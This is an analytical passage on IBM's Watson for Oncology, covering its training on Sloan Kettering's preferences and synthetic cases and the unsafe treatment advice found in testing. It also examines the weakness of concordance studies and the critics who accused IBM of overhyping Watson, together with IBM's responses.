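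According to STAT's 2017 investigation, a couple of dozen doctors at this one hospital determined all of the product's recommendations. Watson searched the medical literature only for studies that supported them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, saw the effect of this when Watson recommended a taxane for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally used that chemotherapy drug only when cancer had reached the nodes. Watson cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and it could not explain the choice.

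Watson for Oncology relied on reasoning that doctors had done beforehand, whereas DeepQA had weighed evidence to choose its answers. The product learned which treatments Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, not which patients had lived longer, although Kelly had suggested on television that it learned from outcomes.

The claim "You don't program it" was also misleading, because people did so much of the work by hand. After nearly six years, the system covered seven types of cancer. IEEE Spectrum had described this manual work in 2015 and compared it with Internist-1, a 1970s program that encoded one internal medicine expert's knowledge. IBM was selling something fairly close to the expert systems whose collapse Schank had predicted in the 1980s.

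Packaging the judgment of good doctors is reasonable in principle. Andrew Seidman, one of Sloan Kettering's lead trainers, told STAT that theirs was "a very unapologetic bias", based on vast experience, and that he wanted to share it with doctors who rarely saw a given cancer. But customers thought Watson drew on doctors around the world. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of thoracic oncology told patients that it was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that it held data on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. IBM's press releases did name Sloan Kettering as the trainer, but Rometty had spoken of all the best doctors in the world, and Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general.

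### Unsafe advice in testing

The next summer, STAT obtained parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given to colleagues in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes one error from the slides, in which Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal hemorrhages, and its label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

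Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came up in system testing and that no real patient had received it. The slides do not mention harm to any patient, so the episode does not show that Watson injured people, and testing is meant to find such errors. However, IBM was already selling the product, and Norden blamed the training in his slides, a more general problem than a single bad answer. One or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using between 106 (ovarian) and 635 (lung) "synthetic" cases, in which the doctors and engineers had made the patients up. Nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases were needed.

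Sloan Kettering had a reason for using invented cases. It had started with real patients' records in 2014, but standards of care change quickly, and old records show what doctors did under the old standards. Invented cases can follow the new ones. But invented patients have no outcomes, so a system trained on them cannot learn which treatments worked. The hospital did not mention this drawback. Yet STAT reported that in the spring of 2018 Kelly told an audience that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". His statement is hard to reconcile with the hospital's explanation, or with Rometty's promise that IBM would be open about training.

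IBM called the 2018 report "not an accurate or timely representation". In a statement quoted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018), the company said that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and that 11 software releases in the past year had added national treatment guidelines, among other things. The objection about timeliness is fair, since the slides were a year old, and adding the guidelines answered one of Norden's complaints, that Sloan Kettering's advice sometimes departed from them. IBM also said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of 84,000 patients. These figures measure sales and use and don't show whether the patients were better off.

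### Agreement with doctors

IBM's main scientific evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's recommendation matched the doctors' choice. Because the doctors could be wrong, a high figure does not show that Watson's recommendations were correct.

Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment and that the doctors choose it for 80 of them. A program that copies the doctors exactly has a concordance of 100 percent and repeats all 20 of their mistakes. A program that always picks the best treatment matches the doctors only on the 80 patients they got right, so its concordance is 80 percent. A program that repeats the 20 mistakes and matches the doctors on just 60 of the patients they got right also has a concordance of 80 percent, but it picks the best treatment for only 60 patients.

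The concordance rates STAT collected in 2017 ranged from about 33 percent in an unpublished Danish study to 96 percent for some cancers elsewhere. The Danish hospital decided not to buy the product, and one of its directors, Leif Jensen, said Watson put too much weight on American studies. But concordance rates do not prove whether Watson's advice was good or bad. Since Watson had learned Sloan Kettering's preferences, they largely measured how closely a hospital's practice resembled Sloan Kettering's. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

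The rate also depends on what counts as a match. Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options* reports a study of 638 breast cancers at Manipal Hospitals in India, where concordance was 90 percent overall, 80 percent for cancers that had not spread and 45 percent for those that had. The overall figure is higher than both of the others, so it probably used a looser definition of a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Concordance was 82 percent when either a green or an orange option counted as a match (in the eight studies that allowed this count) and 53 percent when only green options counted. Results varied widely even for one kind of cancer. Of two later studies of colorectal cancer, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal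 Cancer* found a rate of 67 percent among 175 patients, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91 percent among 250.

A more informative test judges the doctors' choices along with Watson's. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) did this at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. The team, which included IBM employees, paired Watson's green options with the treatments patients had received. The two treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's experienced oncologists rated the treatments in the other 147 pairs without knowing which came from Watson.

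The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctors' in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both options. If the doctors had always followed Watson, they would have replaced an unacceptable treatment with an acceptable one 19 times and done the opposite 47 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Watson, because "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, but it also favored Watson by leaving out cases in which its options were not available in Thailand. When the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times out of 32. The 19 cases suggest that Watson could have helped as a second opinion if the doctors could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

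### Too many papers or too few trials

IBM's case for Watson in cancer rested on the idea that doctors cannot keep up with research. Sharpless told *60 Minutes* that 8,000 new papers appeared every day, and that his group had been choosing treatments based on information that was sometimes one or two years out of date.

David Howard, who studies health policy at Emory University, thought this story was only "superficially plausible". In comments to the journalist Mary Chris Jaklevic, which appear in Mind Matters' *IBM's Watson Is NOT Our New Computer Overlord*, he said the real problem was too little information. Few of the published articles are high-quality randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Oncologists often have to choose between drugs that no such trial has compared directly, and a program cannot find those missing comparisons by reading every paper.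 The bladder cancer session, where the three specialists lacked trials rather than time to read, supports Howard's view.

Sharpless and Howard were talking about different tasks. The task in North Carolina was to find out whether a drug or trial existed for a patient with a certain mutation. One recent paper or trial listing could be enough, so fast reading helps a lot. Watson for Oncology had to recommend the best of several known treatments. Reading helps much less with that, and the product did not choose treatments by reading anyway. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, and that "it's been a struggle to update" the system, because people had to put in the new literature and new cases.

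### The defense of the product

By September 2017, no independent study had tested whether Watson for Oncology worked. The existing studies were conference abstracts, and all but one came from a paying customer or had IBM staff as coauthors. Norden told STAT that IBM should not have had to run a clinical trial before selling the product. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked. Medicine does accept many practices without randomized trials, and he thought that bringing the best information to a decision was obviously good.

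The parachute is a poor comparison, though. Nobody needs a trial of parachutes because almost everyone who jumps without one dies. A cancer patient without Watson usually still has an oncologist, so any benefit from adding Watson would be modest and hard to separate from other effects without a trial. In his June 2017 slides, Norden also gave a less principled reason for avoiding one, warning that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". He added that the concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

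Doctors who used Watson had better arguments for it. At Manipal, a board of 20 physicians typically studied a case for a week and discussed it for an hour, and S.P. Somashekhar told STAT that for every case they discussed, there were five they could not get to. Watson usually gave the same answer in seconds. If the board's advice is good, a tool that quickly reproduces it is useful for the other five patients, and a high concordance rate is relevant here. In Taipei, Jeng-Fong Chiou said that Watson spared doctors from looking up survival rates for each treatment. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, five doctors sat with the patient in front of a screen showing Watson's advice, and Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said that junior doctors could now use the data to challenge their seniors. Data entry offset some of the time saved, since hospitals that did not link Watson to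 their medical records had to type in each patient's details. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this.

The strongest case for the product came from UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital. The hospital had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100 percent of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital, said that this was "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about". These patients would otherwise have relied on a doctor with little or no training in cancer, so Sloan Kettering's preferences, delivered through Watson, may well have been an improvement, but IBM had not completed any study of Watson's effect on patients. IBM and Sloan Kettering had always said that Watson was meant to support a doctor's judgment, but a generalist who accepts nearly every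 suggestion is poorly placed to catch one like the bevacizumab recommendation.

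## What other critics said and how IBM answered

Critics said that IBM oversold Watson well before STAT looked into the cancer product. In May 2013 IBM announced that ANZ, one of Australia's four big banks, would use Watson in its wealth management division. An analyst at Forrester, a market research firm, responded in *Make no mistake* that Watson provided only the "illusion of cognitive computing".

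### What the names promised

The analyst compared Watson to a magician, who needs the right stage for a trick to work. *Jeopardy!* clues follow a format and have factual answers, though they look unruly, and the analyst expected very different results on other problems. Forrester preferred the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" at least makes clear that the intelligence isn't real. IBM had avoided that term because it sounded too strong.

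The analyst's standard for real intelligence requires context and intuition as well as recall. Like Schank's, it reduces the argument to a dispute over the meaning of a word. The post is more useful on what IBM was selling. It describes Watson as something that a customer and IBM have to build together, and says the name made it sound like something one could buy. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, reports that several large companies among the early customers had been interested in Watson as IBM portrayed it, then found a set of technologies that someone would have to integrate on their premises. IBM responded by setting up business units to turn the technology into finished products, which did address this complaint.

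Meanwhile, IBM put the Watson name on more and more things. In *IBM's Watson Is Everywhere, But What Is It?*, Knight (2016) wrote that very little of the technology that won *Jeopardy!* remained in Watson, and that commercials portraying it as "some sort of super-smart Siri" didn't help. In *IBM's Watson Won Jeopardy, But Can It Win the Business of Artificial Intelligence?* (Simonite, 2017), machine-learning consultant Sabri Sansoy said he routinely had to talk clients out of expectations based on the marketing. Many of them thought Watson was a single general intelligence "that can do everything".

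The name confused some critics too. In a July 2017 Forbes column that MacSurfer reprinted, Jason Bloomberg complained that IBM had not released a new version of Watson since 2011, although Watson was no longer a single program. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, separated the two. In the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, he counted the *Jeopardy!* victory among the field's real achievements, but specified that he meant the program and not "the brand that came later", where he saw "a lot of hype" (Etzioni, 2017).

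*Watson Chief Architect* (Linke, 2017) reports that Ruchir Puri, IBM's chief architect for Watson, said at an MIT event that same July that there was a lot of hype around AI and that "what it can do is very small". He was talking about AI in general, but the Dylan commercial had included no such caveat.

Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Sloan Kettering, often heard that the cancer product wasn't "real AI". *How IBM Watson Overpromised* (2019), an IEEE Spectrum article, argues that "real AI" doesn't match what a working product for today's doctors requires. A general doctor in Mongolia has little reason to care whether a sound recommendation came from machine learning or from three oncologists in New York color-coding treatments. The difference matters more to a hospital that pays for Watson expecting it to find treatments the hospital's specialists don't know about.

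### Claims without evidence

Etzioni was blunter in Wired than in his lecture. He told Simonite that the original system was "a terrific achievement" but that IBM had badly over-claimed since, and that "the only intelligent thing about Watson is their PR department". His remark isn't evidence, but Simonite also spoke to a customer who had some.

Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, used Watson to build a program that answered questions from students in his online course on AI. Its answers were usually right, but it left many questions unanswered because extending its range required people to label so much data by hand. Goel gradually moved the program off Watson but kept using Watson for other projects.

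Puri replied that some of the criticism was "antiquated". IBM was introducing starter packs that came with knowledge of a field such as banking or retail. It also planned to use transfer learning, which applies part of what a system has learned on one problem to another. As a plan, this addresses Goel's complaint and one of Bloomberg's, that training Watson on cancer gave it no knowledge of heart disease. Better software could not fix Etzioni's complaint, which was about what IBM had already told people. A month later, Gizmodo wrote in *Why Everyone Is Hating on IBM Watson* (2017) that IBM had "damaged its reputation with overhyped marketing".

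The lack of evidence was harder to excuse in medicine. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research who had worked on Watson, said at a Boston conference in January 2018 that if Watson had yet had a profound effect, a peer-reviewed journal would have published it. Kohn also thought that published studies and guidelines gave doctors too little information about the individual patient, and that AI should learn from real-world data instead (Black, 2018, *Healthcare AI Must Use Real-World Data to Avoid Generalization*). His argument about Watson still holds, because IBM had every reason to publish a large benefit if it had found one.

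IBM had already answered this charge by telling STAT that it had presented data on Watson at industry gatherings and in peer-reviewed journals. But that did not address the critics' question, which was whether patients did better. STAT had found no published study of that.

Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who had written a book on AI in health care, thought IBM had little to gain from a clinical trial. Regulators didn't require one, and hospitals were already using the product. He told STAT that a marginal result would be "really bad news to the whole IBM". Norden's internal slides show that at least one person at the company reasoned the same way. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told the same reporters that a system that helps treat patients should first have to be proven safe and effective, and she wanted tighter regulation, according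 to Scientific American.

### "Watson is a joke"

On May 8, 2017, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said on CNBC that Watson was "a joke, just to be completely honest". MedCity News' *VC calls IBM Watson "a joke"* reports that he considered Google and Amazon far ahead of everyone else and doubted that IBM was collecting data on the scale that machine learning requires. He said IBM excelled at using its sales and marketing to "convince people who have asymmetrically less knowledge to pay for something". He also thought Watson was named after the Sherlock Holmes character, but IBM had named it after its founder, Thomas J. Watson.

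He was wrong about the data too, at least in health care. The year before, IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven, a company with the records of 100 million patients. IBM didn't mention this in its reply, which was mostly a list of uses. IBM said Watson was in clinical use in the United States and five other countries. It had been trained on six types of cancer, with eight more planned for that year, and nearly half of the 25 largest life sciences companies used it. IBM ended by asking whether "any serious person" would consider "saving lives, enhancing customer service and driving business innovation a joke".

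The list shows that Watson had customers, which is a fair answer to someone who calls it a joke, but it doesn't compare Watson with anything from Google or Amazon. The closing question appeals to Watson's aims rather than its results, since Palihapitiya had not mocked saving lives and IBM had no study showing that Watson saved any. The promised total was 14 cancers (six plus eight) by the end of 2017. IBM gave the number as 13 in the summer of 2018, so it nearly kept that promise, though perhaps late.

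In June an IBM spokeswoman gave Darrow a version of the same reply that was easier to defend because it claimed much less. She wrote that it would be hard for "any serious person" to conclude that Watson wasn't working on some of society's most significant issues "and making progress".

Palihapitiya partly retracted his remark the next day. He told CNBC that he "probably should have been more careful" with his words, but added that a company he had been building for seven years was probably doing better work than IBM, and that he would love to see the two compete directly. CNBC understood him to mean Syapse, which makes software for precision medicine, so he was criticizing a competitor. Some of Watson's defenders also had commercial interests. André König, whose company was an IBM partner, replied that anyone who called Watson a joke was also calling the hundreds of companies that had built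 on it a joke.

The investment bank Jefferies made a more careful case that July. Axios' *IBM's Watson gets no love on Wall Street* quotes its analyst, James Kisner, as calling Watson "one of the more mature cognitive computing platforms". He worried instead about cost, because Watson had exacting standards for customers' data, and about hiring, because IBM seemed "outgunned in the talent war" by companies such as Amazon. He thought IBM would barely cover the cost of the capital it had invested, even on the most optimistic revenue estimates.

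Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, complained to STAT that IBM was investing too little in Watson. According to Scientific American, IBM said that it had created the market for AI and was pleased with Watson's progress. It also said that Watson and its other new businesses had together added more than $20 billion in three years, which had taken Facebook and Amazon over 13 years. But that figure combines Watson with all of IBM's other new businesses, and IBM did not publish Watson's revenue separately, so nobody outside the company could test the claim. Rometty said IBM withheld the revenue figure to protect a young business. On the competition for talent, IBM told STAT that it had more than 5,000 open positions in the United States. The openings show that IBM wanted to hire, but not whether the best researchers wanted to work there.

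### The wrong task

Some of the best criticism came from people who had worked on Watson. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that soon after the *Jeopardy!* victory, David Ferrucci, whose team had engineered Watson, warned his colleagues on the business side about what they were promising. He explained that Watson was built to identify word patterns and predict answers for a trivia game, and that it might well fail a second-grade reading comprehension test. His colleagues listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message," Ferrucci recalled. He left IBM the following year.

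Kohn had advised the company to begin with what he called "credibility demonstrations", such as predicting whether a particular patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said to Lohr. Such predictions are easier to check than cancer treatment recommendations. The patient either has the reaction or doesn't, usually soon, so the developers can count the program's mistakes and correct them. For *Jeopardy!*, they had thousands of old clues with known answers, but there is no known best treatment to check against for a patient whose bladder cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy.

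Suchi Saria, who researches medical AI and runs a company in the field, has chosen a problem of Kohn's type. She works on software that monitors hospital patients' records and warns of sepsis, the body's overreaction to an infection, before it becomes hard to treat. In *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, the second of Aventine's two podcast episodes on Watson, Marcus says Saria thinks Watson was too ambitious. Saria herself says, more gently, that people at the front of a fast-moving technology have to approach it "with humility".

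In the same episode, Isaac Kohane, who chairs the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, blames the failure on poor handling of data and on expectations that didn't fit the facts. He says that cleaning data and getting access to it are 80 percent of the job in machine learning, and that IBM did this part badly. He illustrates the difficulty with the example of white men in late middle age with a low white blood cell count. Their chance of dying within three years is under 3 percent if the blood test was done at three in the afternoon, but 53 percent if it was done at three in the morning, because nobody draws blood at that hour unless the patient is in the hospital and looks very ill. In 63 percent of the laboratory tests his group studied, the time and place of the test predicted more than the result did.

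A program that learns from medical records has to cope with traps like this. Watson for Oncology largely avoided them only because it learned doctors' preferences rather than patients' outcomes. So Kohane's example is a better argument against the system Kelly described on television than against the one hospitals bought.

Ari Caroline, who led a team of analysts at Sloan Kettering, had hoped to work on the records problem with IBM. He told Marcus that in breast cancer the diagnosis code often gives the extent of the disease, but the doctor choosing a treatment also needs to know whether the tumor is HER2-positive, which is recorded in the written notes. Caroline proposed joint research on getting Watson to read the notes. He says IBM wanted "a lot of data" and time with the doctors. He also says the early system made recommendations even when it had too little information. If so, IBM had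 lost the most valuable feature of the *Jeopardy!* program, which did not answer when its confidence was low. Caroline left the project around 2014 on bad terms, so his account covers only its first years and comes from someone with a grievance. IBM did not respond to Aventine.

IBM answered these critics late and conceded a good deal. Rob Thomas, who had run the Watson business, told Lohr in 2021 that "innovation is always a process". He divided the history into the technical achievement of *Jeopardy!*, some years of "experimentation" with big services contracts, and a turn toward products. This account is reasonable, but the years of experimentation include February 2017, when Rometty told an audience of hospital technology managers that cognitive health care was mainstream.

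### Two outside defenses

David Freedman defended the technology in MIT Technology Review in 2017. He expected Watson to become "a leader in applying AI to health care's woes". In a passage quoted in Bloomberg's column, he wrote that most of the criticism was a reaction to IBM's "overly optimistic claims" about its progress rather than to any particular flaw in the technology. He thought a shortage of usable medical data, a problem for everyone in the field, was holding Watson back.

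Accepting this defense means accepting most of the critics' case, since Etzioni and Gizmodo were objecting to IBM's claims. The defense also favors IBM by treating the trouble with doctors' notes as a data problem only. The company had sold Watson as a system that could read ordinary language, and doctors' notes are ordinary language, if untidy. A system that can't read them has a technical problem too.

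The physician Joel Selanikio went further in 2018, in *The Shaming of Watson*. He argued that MD Anderson had ended its project over contracting irregularities, and that the auditors had found fault with everything except Watson. They had even recorded an accuracy "near 90 percent" in pilot tests for lung cancer. But in the same sentence, the auditors added that the system needed significant updating before further tests. Selanikio also wrote that there was no sign that anyone on the hospital's medical staff saw Watson itself as a problem, but Lynda Chin had described problems with it to STAT the year before, in an article he discusses at length.

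Selanikio's argument is stronger when he objects to STAT's disappointment that Watson gave a lung cancer specialist no new information. He writes that a computer that gives the same recommendation as an oncologist with years of training is "a goddamn miracle of technology". The agreement is less impressive because oncologists had taught Watson which treatments to recommend, though such recommendations could still be useful to a hospital without oncologists. Selanikio admits that IBM "hyped it relentlessly" and that Watson needed more clinical validation and more peer-reviewed studies.

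### After the hype

In 2021 the Allen Institute tested Watson's language tools for Lohr's article in the New York Times. It compared them with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard tasks, such as picking out the people and places in a text or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Watson did as well as the other three and sometimes better. "I was quite surprised," said Etzioni, who had made the joke about the PR department four years earlier. He added that IBM had "gotten its act together, certainly in these capabilities".

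The result shows that by 2021 IBM had caught up with its rivals on some basic tasks, including the kind of sentiment analysis its Tone Analyzer had done badly in 2015. It doesn't show that Palihapitiya was wrong in 2017, because the software had changed since, and it has no bearing on cancer. By then IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology and discontinued Watson for Genomics, which Ned Sharpless's team had tested in North Carolina. Sharpless told Lohr that his doctors and IBM's engineers had first "talked past each other for about a year", because the doctors had seen *Jeopardy!* and expected an answer machine.

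IBM now used the Watson name mostly for routine office software. The insurer Anthem, for example, used Watson Assistant to handle customers' questions. IBM counted 40,000 Watson customers, more than twice as many as four years earlier. After ten years, its advertising had also become more modest, a change Kohn might have approved of. One commercial promised only that Watson would "automate the little things" so that companies could think about bigger ones.

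IBM gave up the word "cognitive" more gradually. It renamed its Cognitive Solutions segment Cloud & Cognitive Software in 2019, and from January 2022 it called the segment Software in its financial reports. In 2023 it launched a line of AI products called watsonx and described it as an AI platform, using the term it had once avoided. The investment firm Francisco Partners bought most of the health business in 2022 and renamed it Merative.

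By then, others were using Watson as a lesson. In 2021 the medical marketing magazine MM+M called it "a marketing story" and a cautionary tale for its readers, and IBM declined to comment. Vuori (2023) wrote a teaching case about Watson for the business school INSEAD. According to its summary, senior managers and the media claimed Watson would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors. Rometty had said in 2017 that the technology would assist doctors, not replace them, so people now remember some of the promises as even larger than they were.
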